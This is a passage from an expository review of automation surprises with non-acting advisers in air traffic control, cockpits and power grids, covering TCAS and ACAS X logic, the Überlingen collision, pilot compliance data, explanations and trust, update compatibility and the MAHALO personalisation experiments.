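An operator who notices a mismatch may not understand it. In a 2015 flight simulator experiment that Meyer and colleagues describe, researchers tracked pilots' eyes while the automation behaved unexpectedly. The pilots only had to turn a knob to reduce the selected speed. Most got stuck, and many kept disconnecting and reconnecting the autopilot or turning the wrong knobs. Their eyes moved around more than usual but rested on things for less time, so they took in less even though they were searching harder.

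Rankin and colleagues suggest that this kind of behaviour occurs because people rarely understand a complex system completely and rely on whichever local explanation seems plausible. They also tend to explain away observations that contradict it. Practice helps, but what people learn in training may not carry over to other settings. In a 2013 study that Rankin and colleagues cite, pilots quickly dealt with abnormal events in the setting they knew from training, but failed to recognise similar events in a different one. Another study found that expert air traffic controllers were better than novices at noticing subtle cues that their understanding was wrong.

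A wrong conclusion can stay harmless if someone corrects it early. Meyer and colleagues distinguish three degrees of escalation. In the first, only the operator's expectation needs correcting. In the second, the effects reach the working position, for instance as a wrong entry in the system. In the third, they change what an aircraft does. An adviser takes no action itself, so a mismatch can reach the third degree only through something the operator does or fails to do.

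### The operator, the design or the situation

Researchers disagree about the cause of these mismatches. In a model that Parasuraman and Manzey published in 2010, complacency leads people to pay less attention to the automation and lose track of what it is doing. Rankin and colleagues instead emphasize the situation. Their pilots had to interpret ambiguous signals from systems too complex for anyone to know in full, often with little time and several goals to balance. An airline that accepts the first account will try to make its pilots less complacent, while one that accepts the second will simplify its systems or train its pilots on scenarios with contradictory information.

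De Boer and Dekker tested the two models on a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots, 180 of whom described their most recent surprise. They concluded that the data fitted the situational model on three points:

- **Trust.** The complacency model implies that even one failure may reduce trust considerably. But 59% of the pilots said that their trust had not changed, and only 9% reported a reduction in the upper half of a six-point scale.
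- **Discovery.** If complacent pilots stop paying attention, an alert or a colleague should have to point out the problem. But 89% had noticed it themselves, while an alert had warned 7% and the other pilot had told 5%.
- **Cause.** Pilots blamed a system malfunction in 63% of the events, a wrong manual input in 24% and a lack of system knowledge in 19%. The paper gives 12% for too much trust and 8% for poor situation awareness.

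The result on trust is the most convincing of the three, although it relies on pilots' own accounts. The result on discovery is weak because the survey asked about surprises that pilots remembered, so it missed any mismatch they never noticed. Complacency would have done the most harm in those cases.

The paper's comparison of causes mixes percentages of two different totals. Pilots could name several causes, and they gave 315 for the 180 events. They mentioned too much trust 38 times, which is 12% of the causes but 21% of the events. The figure for malfunctions is a share of events, and those for manual input and knowledge appear to be as well. If so, pilots blamed too much trust slightly more often than a lack of knowledge, which is the reverse of what the paper reports.

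De Boer and Dekker also treat most of the reported malfunctions as misunderstandings. They reason that certified aircraft systems rarely break, so a pilot who reports a malfunction has probably seen the system do something its designer intended. This may be true, but they did not check it in the survey, and malfunctions are by far the largest category.

When an operator doesn't know enough to predict a system's behaviour, the fault does not clearly lie with either the operator or the design, because the design determines how much there is to know. In 2017, researchers asked 202 airline pilots to explain five unexpected behaviours of aircraft automation. The share of complete and correct answers ranged from 19% to 86% depending on the behaviour, and it fell as the automation became more complex. Pilots with more flight experience did no better. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that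 surprises mainly happen to people who have not learned enough, and more training of the same kind would probably not have helped much.

Poor understanding and a lack of transparency are still common problems with complex cockpit systems, according to *Aircraft automation and human performance* (Hörhager, 2025), which analysed 496 incidents reported to NASA's aviation safety database.

When a design decision in an adviser surprises an operator, it is often because the operator didn't know about it. A controller who doesn't know that a tool ignores military airspace may be surprised by its advice, but an engineer decided that the tool would ignore it, and perhaps also that the screen would not show this.

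### Four forms of surprise from an adviser

Meyer and colleagues reviewed incident reports from the air traffic control centre in Malmö, where tools gather and analyse information but do not act. The tools calculate a profile for each flight from fixed data, such as the aircraft type's usual rate of climb, and from changing data, such as its position and what the controller has entered. An error or unusual value in any of this data can produce a result the controller does not expect. The reports describe missing, misleading and superfluous conflict warnings, and flight profiles that changed unexpectedly.

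An adviser that takes no action can still surprise its operator with its recommendation. An air traffic controller looking at flights A and B may expect the adviser to recommend a left turn for A, but see it recommend a descent for B. The adviser may be responding to a different problem because it takes a third aircraft into account. It may have found a different solution to the same problem. Or it may be recommending the action earlier or later than suits the controller's plan for the rest of the traffic.

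Meyer and colleagues interviewed five experts in aviation psychology and safety, who largely agreed that an automation surprise is a conflict of strategies between the operator and the automation. They noted that a colleague with unusual working habits can surprise people for similar reasons. But a controller can usually ask the colleague what they have in mind. Two sources of advice can also contradict each other, as in the 2002 collision over Überlingen, when a controller and a cockpit system gave the same crew opposite instructions.

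Advice may also appear and vanish. Suppose a tool warns a controller when it predicts that two flights will pass within 5 nautical miles of each other. Two flights are approaching a crossing point at right angles, both at 450 knots, one from 60 nautical miles away and the other from 67. The tool predicts that they will pass just under 5 nautical miles apart, so it warns the controller. Over the next few seconds it receives slightly different estimates of the more distant flight's speed. These can move the predicted distance above 5 nautical miles and back below it, so that the warning disappears and then returns.

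| Estimated speed of the more distant flight | Predicted separation | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| 450 knots | 4.9 nautical miles | On |
| 448 knots | 5.1 nautical miles | Off |
| 452 knots | 4.8 nautical miles | On |

The traffic has hardly changed, and the tool has applied its rule correctly each time. A small change in the estimated wind could explain all three rows. The controller sees only the warning, so the tool seems inconsistent about whether there is a conflict. Displaying the predicted distance would make the cause much easier to see.

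Engineers could stop the flicker by keeping a warning on the screen until the predicted separation exceeds 5.5 nautical miles. In this example, the warning would stay on throughout. But the tool would also keep warning about some pairs that will pass safely, which adds to the false alarms.

An adviser that optimises can switch back and forth between two recommendations in the same way. The railway dispatcher saw the system's advice reverse completely, from holding the freight train to holding the express, because one forecast had changed by two minutes. If the dispatcher has already called the driver, the consequences of the reversal go beyond irritation.

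Missing advice is harder to notice because nothing on the screen changes. Controllers can be surprised by a missing warning only if they have already found the conflict themselves, and then they no longer need the warning. Otherwise they see an ordinary screen, as did the controllers who missed the conflict in Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment.

An adviser can give different advice in cases that look the same. Meyer and colleagues show two vertical profiles that the system in Malmö can calculate for the same flight, depending on its parameters and inputs. Only one takes account of a military area. A controller who sees one profile in the morning and the other in the afternoon may see no difference between the two situations, because it lies in data they had no reason to look at. A software update can also change the advice overnight in cases that look the same. Controllers have said they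 want such differences explained.

Safety assessors could look for such surprises before a system enters service, but 15 of the 17 assessment methods and frameworks that Meyer and colleagues reviewed offered no explicit support for finding them. The team therefore devised a procedure in which assessors list each piece of information the operator relies on for a safety decision, then ask how it could mislead the operator, for example by arriving too late or looking too much like something else.

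The procedure worked well in a workshop on an AI assistant that recommends solutions to conflicts, although only two controllers took part. It worked less well with controllers who ran airport towers remotely using systems that had been in service for years. They struggled to say what they expected of those systems, or even which parts were automated. Meyer and colleagues suggest that this was because the controllers were so used to the systems. If they are right, experienced operators may be poor at naming the expectations they depend on most.

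### What controllers and pilots report

*Automation Surprise in Air Traffic Control* (Meyer, Fritz and colleagues, 2025) presents a survey of 47 en-route controllers, who handle aircraft between airports, in Malmö and Stockholm (LFV's 2024 report gives the number as 48). The controllers use Thales's TopSky system, and the tools in the study included medium-term conflict detection, the short-term conflict alert and warnings about low altitude or restricted airspace. The researchers based their questions on the Dutch pilot survey so that they could compare the answers.

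| | Swedish controllers | Dutch pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 47 | 200 |
| Average frequency of surprises | 0.6 per shift | About 3 per year |
| Blamed a system malfunction | 42% | 63% |
| Blamed a lack of system knowledge | 23% | 19% |
| Consequences | No loss of separation | Undesired aircraft state in under 10% of cases, damage in one |

The 2025 slides also include a figure of one surprise every 2.6 months, which seems to contradict 0.6 per shift. The figure appears in a comparison of controllers with pilots and apparently refers to the pilots. In the original survey, *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts (2017) reported an average of three a year, or one every four months. The slides include no explanation for the difference, so the published figure is safer to use.

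The gap between the professions is very large on either figure. A controller who works 180 shifts a year would have about 108 surprises, compared with three for a pilot. The Dutch pilots typically made 28 flights a month, so three surprises a year is about one every 112 flights.

Some of this gap probably comes from what people counted as a surprise. The Dutch survey asked pilots about the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" Meyer and colleagues describe the controllers' surprises as mild, with reactions such as curiosity, slight irritation or brief confusion. A controller also watches many flights at once while the tools keep revising their predictions, so small surprises have more chances to occur.

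Medium-term conflict detection seems to have accounted for 80% of the surprises that controllers attributed to an unclear or false display, and the short-term conflict alert for the other 20%. That makes sense, because a prediction twenty minutes ahead depends on more assumptions than one two minutes ahead. One controller wrote that the tool "didn't indicate a conflict, then suddenly it did, and then it didn't again". The researchers name mistrust as the effect on safety.

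Unclear displays contributed to 23% of the controllers' surprises, and controllers mentioned unclear and false displays more often than pilots did. Fatigue and workload contributed less to controllers' surprises than to pilots'. Swedish controllers rest every hour and can call for help when traffic becomes too heavy, which pilots cannot do during an approach.

Only two of the 47 controllers (4%) associated their surprises with some risk of losing separation. The sample is small, it comes from two centres that use the same system, and the controllers were recalling past events. The figures are good evidence that tools without any power to act regularly surprise professionals, but much weaker evidence of how often this happens elsewhere or how dangerous it is.

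### When nobody is surprised

Both surveys leave out mismatches that nobody noticed. The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 shows how serious such a mismatch can become. FirstEnergy, a power company in Ohio, used an alarm system to alert its operators when a line or other equipment failed. The system could not switch anything itself, so it was an adviser in the sense used here. At about 14:14 it stopped working, and the operators received no message that it had failed.

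Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major transmission lines sagged into trees and disconnected, but the control room received no alarm for any of them. The operators expected an alarm if anything went wrong, so as far as they knew, nothing had gone wrong.

FirstEnergy's operators had signs of trouble. Their screens were updating slowly, and at 14:32 the neighbouring company American Electric Power telephoned about a line that had briefly disconnected, for which they had no alarm. Technical support staff knew that the computers had failed but did not make this clear to the operators. The joint US-Canadian task force that investigated the blackout concluded that operators used their outdated information to discount what others told them, which in Rankin and colleagues' terms means they kept the frame and rejected the data.

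At about 15:42, an operator remarked that people were calling to report failed lines while nothing on the computers seemed to be updating. The operator's surprise came almost an hour and a half after the mismatch began. The task force found that by then the only way to avert the blackout might have been to cut off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, which nobody did. The failures began to spread rapidly just after 16:05, and about 50 million people lost power.

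The alarm failure was one of several causes. The company had not kept the trees away from its lines, and the regional body that should have been monitoring the grid also had computer problems. But if the alarm had worked, the operators would have had a chance to respond when the first line failed at 15:05, instead of learning about all three failures together.

Meyer and colleagues describe a similar error after the disappearance of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH370 in March 2014. When controllers lost radar contact, the airline's operations centre consulted a flight tracker that seemed to show the aircraft still flying. Controllers in Kuala Lumpur passed the positions on to those in Ho Chi Minh City. More than two hours after the aircraft's transponder had stopped, the airline explained that the tracker showed a projection of the planned flight and could not be relied on for the aircraft's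 position. The controllers had trusted a position that looked like a measurement, rather than the absence of a warning as FirstEnergy's operators had.

### Whether surprises from information are less severe

Meyer and colleagues conclude that automation surprises are significantly less severe in air traffic control than in the cockpit. They argue that when automation acts, fewer barriers remain between the surprise and its consequences, and there is less time to recover. A controller who doubts a warning can check the radar, ask the pilot or consult a colleague before any aircraft changes course. LFV's study of incident reports in Malmö likewise treats the tools' inability to act on their own as a crucial safety barrier.

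The argument is sound for surprises that the operator notices in time, but the survey does little to confirm it. If each of the 47 controllers described one event, the true rate of loss of separation could still be as high as about 6%, even though none of them reported one. The pilots reported only one case of damage in 180 events. At that rate, a sample of 47 events would contain no damage about three times out of four. Both surveys are too small to compare rare accidents, and losing separation is a different kind of outcome from damaging an aircraft.

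The total risk from surprises also depends on how often they happen. If a controller has 108 surprises a year and a pilot has three, the controller's average surprise would have to be 36 times less dangerous for the total risk to be equal. It may well be, since many of the controllers' surprises seem to have been no more than a flickering warning. But the surveys give a reasonable estimate only of how often surprises happen, not of how dangerous they are.

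The greater difficulty with the claim is that it concerns surprises, but in the worst cases the mismatch surprised no one until late. When an autopilot does something unexpected, the aircraft's speed, height or heading changes, and the crew has a chance to see this on their instruments, although they may miss it, as Flight 214's crew did. A missing alarm changes nothing on the screen, and a wrong position can look exactly like a correct one. Meyer and colleagues themselves warn that wrong assumptions behind a calculation can seem plausible enough for the operator not to question them, and LFV's 2024 report accepts that most mismatches may go unnoticed.

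Taking no action makes an adviser safer mainly when the operator has and uses another source of information that could contradict it. An air traffic controller with a faulty conflict detection tool still has a radar picture. FirstEnergy's operators received telephone calls from people who could see the lines failing, but for more than an hour they trusted the silent alarm system instead.

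## How operators learn to predict an adviser

Operators are less likely to be surprised by an AI adviser if they can predict what it will recommend and where it is likely to go wrong. Trainers have to decide how much of the adviser's logic to teach them.

Training could cover how the adviser computes its output, including the inputs, the formulas and the order of the steps, or it could cover only when to trust the output. The operator who overrode the adviser in storms did well with that knowledge alone. But if an adviser issues advice only once in several years, its operator has to learn when to trust it from someone who knows how it works.

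The collision avoidance system in airliner cockpits is an adviser of this kind, and it shows which parts of the logic operators need.

### A rule that a pilot can learn

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a last defence for when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. It tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders, which report their identity and altitude. It first warns the crew of the traffic and, if the danger persists, issues a resolution advisory, a spoken and displayed instruction such as "climb, climb". The crew normally flies the manoeuvre, so TCAS is an adviser even though its advice is worded as an order.

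Two aircraft that are 6 nautical miles apart and closing at 720 knots will meet in 6/720 of an hour, or 30 seconds. TCAS's basic test uses this time, which engineers call tau, instead of distance. Between 10,000 and 20,000 feet, TCAS issues a resolution advisory when tau falls to 30 seconds, provided the aircraft are also too close vertically or soon will be.

The plain ratio fails when aircraft close slowly. Two aircraft 0.9 nautical miles apart and closing at 30 knots have a tau of 108 seconds, but a slight turn by either could bring them together much sooner. Engineers therefore added a distance modification, which FAA slides list with tau among the criteria for an advisory. The adjusted time is (r² − D²)/(rc), where r is the distance, c is the closing speed and D is the distance modification, 0.8 nautical miles in this altitude band. The adjusted time for the slow pair is 23 seconds,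 so TCAS issues an advisory. For the fast pair it is 29.5 seconds, almost the same as the plain ratio.

According to the same slides, TCAS compares a climb with a descent and selects the one that achieves the required vertical distance from the other aircraft, between 300 and 700 feet. If both would achieve it, TCAS selects the one that does not cross the other aircraft's altitude. It issues no advisory if the two aircraft will pass far enough apart horizontally.

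A pilot can learn all of this in a classroom, but can't use it to check an advisory in flight. The traffic display does not show the closing speed, and 30 seconds is too short to redo the calculation and still manoeuvre.

### Why pilots have to comply at once

A typical advisory calls for a climb of 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. If the other aircraft stays level and the climb reaches its full rate immediately, a pilot who responds after 5 of the 30 seconds gains 625 feet before the aircraft meet, while one who spends another ten seconds thinking gains 375 feet.

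According to FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, delay or reluctance in following a resolution advisory can greatly reduce or cancel its protection, and a crew that does not respond "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation". Pilots therefore learn one policy for all resolution advisories, which engineers and regulators worked out in advance when they had time, rather than a method for judging each one.

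Even this policy depends on some facts about the system. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft that has no working transponder. It does not account for what the controller has told the crew, and the controller may not learn of an advisory until a pilot reports it.

### Two instructions over Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 carrying cargo to Brussels collided over Überlingen in southern Germany. All 60 passengers and 11 crew members died (FAA, *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*).

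Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet. At 21:34:49 the controller told the Tu-154's crew to descend quickly, and they began to do so. Seven seconds after the call, TCAS advised the Tu-154 to climb and the 757 to descend. The 757's crew followed their advisory, but the Tu-154's crew kept descending, and the aircraft collided 36 seconds after the advisories began. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the Tu-154's crew did not tell the controller about their advisory.

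The crew had heard the climb advisory. The cockpit recording includes a remark that the system said "climb" and the reply that the controller was guiding them down. It would have helped them choose to keep in mind that the TCAS units on two aircraft coordinate their advisories, so a climb advisory in one cockpit means that the other crew is receiving an instruction to descend or at least not to climb. The formula for tau would not have helped. A pilot who remembers the coordination can infer that descending leads towards the other aircraft, while one who treats TCAS as a second opinion about the traffic might reasonably prefer a controller who can see the whole sector.

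The German investigators named shortcomings at the Swiss control service and ambiguities in the procedures for using TCAS among the causes, so it would be unfair to attribute the accident only to the crew's understanding. EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for the safety of air navigation, says that resolution advisories take precedence over everything except basic dangers such as hitting the ground.

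Crews do not always follow a rule, even when it is clear. On 10 June 2011, a business jet near Fribourg in Switzerland began to climb on a TCAS advisory, then descended because a controller told it to. It passed 0.6 nautical miles horizontally and 50 feet vertically from an Airbus A319. The two pilots were experienced managers at their company, and according to SKYbrary's *A319 / PRM1, en-route, near Fribourg Switzerland, 2011*, the investigators found no explanation for the pilots' actions.

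### How often pilots follow the advice

In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski examined radar data from nine million flight hours. Pilots were following only 38% of resolution advisories eight seconds after they were issued. FlightGlobal reports that pilots had not followed nearly 24% and had flown in the opposite direction in response to 33%. Compliance with plain climb and descent advisories never exceeded 30%, however long they lasted.

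Eight seconds is a strict limit. An aircraft that was descending when the advisory began may not have had time to reverse, so some responses that appear opposite may only be late. Compliance was much better at twelve seconds, but crews still flew almost a third of the advisories incorrectly. The results also depend on the scoring method. EUROCONTROL's full report, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), uses two methods, which may be why Airbus puts incorrect responses at more than 40%.

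Pilots describe their own behaviour more favourably. EUROCONTROL and IATA, the airlines' association, surveyed 3,800 pilots from 95 countries. The leaflet *TCAS RA Not Followed* reports that pilots did not follow 15% of advisories and responded in the opposite direction to 6%. The most common reason for not following one, at 45%, was that the pilot could see the other aircraft. But the pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft, and cannot easily judge by eye whether an aircraft is climbing.

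The radar figures don't show whether pilots understand TCAS. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* points out that the EUROCONTROL study did not examine why pilots failed to comply. Startle, workload and distrust could produce the same radar track as a misunderstanding of TCAS.

The wording of an advisory was a likely cause of one error. An older version of TCAS issued the advisory "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which always called for a reduction. *TCAS II version 7.1* describes many cases in which pilots increased their vertical speed instead. Engineers replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off", which pilots can follow with less knowledge of the system.

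Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, compared several ways to improve pilots' compliance with collision-avoidance advisories. Pilots complied for 96.6% of an advisory's duration on average, but complied fully in only 68% of the runs. A training programme was effective, whereas changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. This fits the time pressure on pilots, who can apply what they already know within seconds but have little time to interpret extra information on a screen.

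So pilots need to understand only the parts of the calculation that let them predict what will happen if they disobey. Coordination between the two aircraft is the best example, because it shows why an alternative that looks sensible is dangerous.

### When nobody can state the rule

ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, makes this distinction more important. MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed it for the FAA using a different method. Its engineers specified a statistical model of how aircraft move and assigned penalties to collisions, unnecessary alerts and changes of advice. A computer then calculated the expected penalty for each possible advisory in each situation and stored the results in a large table. In flight, the system looks up the current situation in the table and selects the advisory with the lowest expected penalty.

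The system can make different decisions in two encounters even if both have a tau of 30 seconds. Suppose it assigns a penalty of 1,000 points to a collision and 10 to an advisory. In the first encounter, the risk of collision is 0.5% if the system waits, even allowing for a later advisory, and 0.1% if it issues one now. The expected penalty is 5 points for waiting and 11 for issuing the advisory, so the system waits. In the second encounter, the risks are 2% and 0.3%. The expected penalty is 20 points for waiting and 13 for issuing the advisory, so the system issues it.

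An instructor can write down the threshold at which TCAS issues an advisory, but no short rule reproduces the lookup table in ACAS X. The instructor can only explain the principle behind the table and the penalties assigned to different outcomes. Pilots can still respond to "climb" in the same way, and the case for complying immediately is unchanged, but it is harder for them to predict when an advisory will appear. A pilot who expects one because TCAS would have issued it may not get one, and cannot easily tell whether the risk is low or the system has a fault.

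For an adviser whose rule nobody can state, the natural substitute is to tell operators what kinds of mistakes it makes and why.

### A reason for errors can raise trust too far

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) tested how explaining an automated aid's mistakes affects trust in *The role of trust in automation reliance*. Students looked at slides of terrain and judged, with the aid's help, whether a camouflaged soldier was present. The students expected the aid to be reliable at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was good. The researchers also told some students that the aid made mistakes because it looked for human shapes, which shadows from trees and similar things could resemble. These students trusted the aid more and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

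The explanation that the aid could mistake shadows for people made its errors seem normal, but it gave participants little help in picking out the slides on which the aid was wrong, because they could not tell which shadows it would misclassify. A warning that an adviser performs poorly in storms is more useful because an operator can see whether there is a storm and act differently. An instructor who explains why an adviser fails should therefore also name a sign that the operator can check and give the error rate when that sign is present. Without this information, the explanation may mainly excuse the adviser's errors.

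The participants were untrained students doing a laboratory task, so the size of the effect may be different in control rooms. But nothing about professional work removes the mechanism. A grid engineer who learns that an adviser "sometimes misjudges solar output because of cloud" may also feel that the problem has been dealt with.

### Updates that move the errors

A software update can make what operators have learned about an adviser's failures out of date. Suppose engineers retrain the adviser in the storm example, and it now gives correct advice in 95% of storm cases instead of 60%, but in 92.5% of ordinary cases instead of 97.5%. Its overall accuracy rises from 90% to 93%. Out of 1,000 cases, an operator who still overrides it in storms is now right in 740 ordinary cases and 160 storm cases, so the operator's accuracy falls from 94% to 90%. The operator follows the adviser only in ordinary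 cases, where it got worse, and so doesn't benefit from its improvement in storms.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this effect in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. Online workers played a game in which they decided whether objects on a production line were defective, with advice from an AI. Through experience, they could learn which kinds of object the adviser got wrong. Partway through, the researchers replaced the adviser with a more accurate one. If the new adviser made mistakes on kinds of object that the old one had got right, the workers' results could get worse despite the better advice.

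The researchers proposed a measure called compatibility, the share of cases the old system got right that the new one also gets right. In the storm example, the old adviser got 900 cases right. The new one can get at most 860 of those right (740 ordinary cases and 120 storm cases), so compatibility is at most 96%. Even that level is low enough to reduce the operator's performance by four percentage points.

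They also tested updates on data about reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk. Ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates. They could make updates more compatible by penalizing, during training, every new error on a case that the old system got right. The penalty usually reduces accuracy somewhat, so engineers have to decide how much to give up.

Later research suggests that the problem is hard to avoid. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) found new errors even when the type of data had not changed, because training involves chance. Two training runs on similar data can produce systems with similar accuracy but different mistakes. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff and colleagues, 2024) tested a method for reducing the problem in language models, which removed up to 40% of the cases in which an updated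 model got something wrong that its predecessor had got right.

Compatibility protects operators from new errors but does not help them benefit from corrections. If the update had improved the adviser in storms and left ordinary cases unchanged, compatibility could have been perfect. The adviser's accuracy would have been 97%, but the operator who still overrode it in storms would have stayed at 94%. Someone has to tell operators what has changed, and they may need practice before they stop acting on the old pattern.

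### An adviser that works like its operator

Engineers could build an adviser that solves problems the way its operators do, instead of teaching operators how the adviser works. Operators could then predict its advice by asking what they would do themselves. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) defines strategic conformance as the degree to which an adviser's solution and the apparent reasoning behind it match the operator's.

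For example, when two aircraft, A and B, approach each other at right angles, the controller can turn A behind B, turn B behind A, turn B in front of A, or turn both slightly. International right-of-way rules specify which aircraft should give way, but controllers often disregard them and turn whichever aircraft they prefer behind the other, because that solution needs little further monitoring. Others prefer to turn both slightly, which shares the delay. An optimiser that minimises extra distance may choose a different solution. All of these solutions can be safe, so a controller may reject one because they prefer a different way of working, not because it is wrong.

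Westin expects an operator who sees a familiar solution to assume that the system reached it for familiar reasons, but the reasons may differ. For example, an adviser might turn aircraft A behind aircraft B because that route is shorter, while the controller would do it because it needs less monitoring. When the other route is shorter, the adviser will choose it, which the controller won't expect. Matching solutions can therefore give an operator confidence in a mental model that fails when conditions change.

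### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

No existing algorithm could guarantee that its advice would match an individual controller's solutions, so Westin and his colleagues used recordings. Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland first solved conflicts by hand in short simulated scenarios. The researchers had made several versions of each scenario by rotating the map and renaming the waypoints. About two weeks later, the controllers worked through the scenarios again with what they believed was an automated aid. Half of its advisories replayed the controller's own earlier solutions, and the other half replayed a colleague's different but workable ones. None of the controllers reported recognising their own solutions.

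The controllers accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues'. They also responded faster to their own, in 4.9 seconds on average against 5.9. That leaves 64 of 256 own solutions, or 25%, that they rejected. (Sixteen controllers with sixteen runs each would yield only half as many advisories as the thesis counts, so each controller presumably did the set twice, once under each of two approval procedures. Under one of these, the system carried out the advisory if the controller did not object within 15 seconds. The researchers found no difference between the procedures and combined the results.)

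The controllers' workload affected acceptance about as much as whose solution the advisory proposed. They accepted 74.6% of advisories in heavy traffic and 57.0% in light traffic. The researchers suggest that controllers under time pressure did not fully evaluate the advice. Acceptance is therefore poor evidence that controllers agreed with the advice, let alone that they judged it well.

One possible explanation for the 25% figure is that people do not always solve the same problem the same way. Westin checked this by comparing each controller's manual solutions to four versions of each conflict, and called a controller consistent if they used the same pattern at least three times. When he considered only which aircraft passed ahead of the other, between 44% and 100% of the controllers were consistent, depending on the conflict. In one conflict, only 6% were consistent when he also compared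 the direction of the turn or speed change. A replay reproduces such details exactly, although the controller may never have cared about them.

A recorded solution may also have been one that the controller regretted. Rejecting it later would be a sign of learning, not of inconsistency.

Another possible explanation is that controllers distrust machines, or dislike advice from anyone. In a follow-up, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn told five experienced controllers that some advisories came from a colleague and others from automation. The controllers rejected only one advisory out of twenty, so the test could show almost nothing about acceptance. In questionnaires, they rated the supposedly human solutions as safer and more like their own, although the solutions were the same. Some admitted accepting advice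 they disagreed with.

The remaining explanation is that the display did not show clearly enough why the advice made sense. Nine trainees used two versions of a diagram that marks which headings and speeds would cause a conflict. They found the version with more information easier to understand, but it did not change how often they accepted advice. They accepted 14 of 18 advisories based on their own solutions and 12 of 18 based on others', a difference that could easily be due to chance.

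Inconsistency is the best supported of these explanations, but none of the studies shows how much of the 25% it accounts for. The original study also had limits. Its controllers had 2.5 years of experience on average, and three were still in training. The simulation ran at four times normal speed without wind or changes of altitude. More importantly, all the advisories were workable, so the study measured whether controllers accept familiar advice but could not show whether they recognise bad advice.

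### MAHALO: matching against transparency

MAHALO, a European research project, compared the effects of strategic conformance and transparency. Its premise was that operators may not need to see the reasons for familiar advice, and may accept unfamiliar advice if they can see the reasons for it. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues) reports experiments with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, and analyses data from 32 of them.

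Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, the same controllers supervised a simulated system that issued a heading advisory for each conflict. The researchers varied the source of the advice:

- Personal advisories imitated the individual controller.
- Group advisories came from a model trained on many controllers' solutions.
- Optimised advisories came from a system that learned by trial and error to keep aircraft apart with little deviation from their routes.

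They also varied the display. The plainest showed only a line for the advised heading. Another added a diagram of headings and speeds that would cause a conflict. The fullest also included text explaining the solution and stating its target separation. Every controller saw all nine combinations in two scenarios. The researchers recorded whether controllers accepted or changed the advice, how much they altered the planned separation and how fast they responded. The controllers also rated their agreement, understanding and workload, and how similar the advice was to their own solution.

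The results did not favour one kind of advice throughout:

| Site and scenario | Separation sought by optimised advice | Advice with the highest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, A | 6.6 nautical miles | Optimised |
| Italy, B | 7.7 nautical miles | No overall difference |
| Sweden, A | 10.7 nautical miles | Personal and optimised |
| Sweden, B | 10.5 nautical miles | Personal and group |

In the first Italian scenario, controllers even rated the optimised advice as more similar to their own solutions than the personal advice was. They changed the separation in the optimised advice by an average of 0.54 nautical miles, compared with 1.62 for the personal advice.

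The researchers gave the optimised system different options at the two sites. In Italy it proposed small turns early, and in Sweden it acted late and kept aircraft about twice the required 5 nautical miles apart. An optimised adviser's behaviour depends on what its designers tell it to optimise, and here that seems to have affected controllers more than the system's not imitating them.

The researchers did not have enough data to train a reliable model of each controller, so they based the personal advisories on patterns in six solutions per scenario. Most controllers had varied their choice of aircraft, turn and separation, as in the earlier experiment. MAHALO's personal condition was therefore a rough test of personalisation.

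Transparency had no overall effect on the controllers' responses, though they tended to be less favourable with more information, contrary to what the researchers expected. For the optimised advice, the researchers divided the controllers by how close its target separation was to the one they usually used. In the second Italian scenario with the fullest display, the typical controller in the closer group left the separation unchanged, while the typical controller in the other group changed it by 2.57 nautical miles.

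The text had told controllers the exact separation behind the advice, so those who wanted a different one could see the disagreement and correct it. Transparency failed to raise acceptance, but it may have helped controllers make informed decisions. The experiment included no faulty advice, so it cannot show which controllers made the better decision. It does show that lower acceptance is not in itself a fault in a display.

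The project's guidelines go further than these results. *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) concludes that highly personalised advice with low transparency brought the greatest benefit, and that transparency is unnecessary as long as the system does the right thing. The results support the first claim only weakly because they were inconsistent across sites. The second claim ignores that controllers cannot know whether the system is doing the right thing without some way to check, and they may be least inclined to check advice that feels familiar.

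### What copying the operator costs

An adviser improves a decision only when it is right and the operator would have been wrong. The storm example had 180 such cases in 1,000. A perfect copy of the operator would have none, because it would make every mistake the operator makes. The copy could save time, and might restore a good habit when the operator is tired, but it could not correct a belief the operator holds consistently.

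Advice that imitates the controller could also make errors harder to catch. A controller who usually leaves too little room behind heavy aircraft would receive advice to do the same, and could take the agreement as confirmation. Cocchioni and colleagues warn that imitation could also make the whole traffic system less efficient. They recommend that future advisers aim for the best solution, adjust it to the individual controller where this is safe, and explain any departure from that controller's preferences.

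Personalized advice also creates a difficulty for teams. Controllers often work in pairs and hand over traffic at the end of a shift. If each has an adviser with a different style, a controller who takes over a sector may find the plans already in progress harder to predict. Westin acknowledges that such workplaces have reason to suppress individual differences. He also raises the ethical objection that conformance can increase trust without improving the system's performance.

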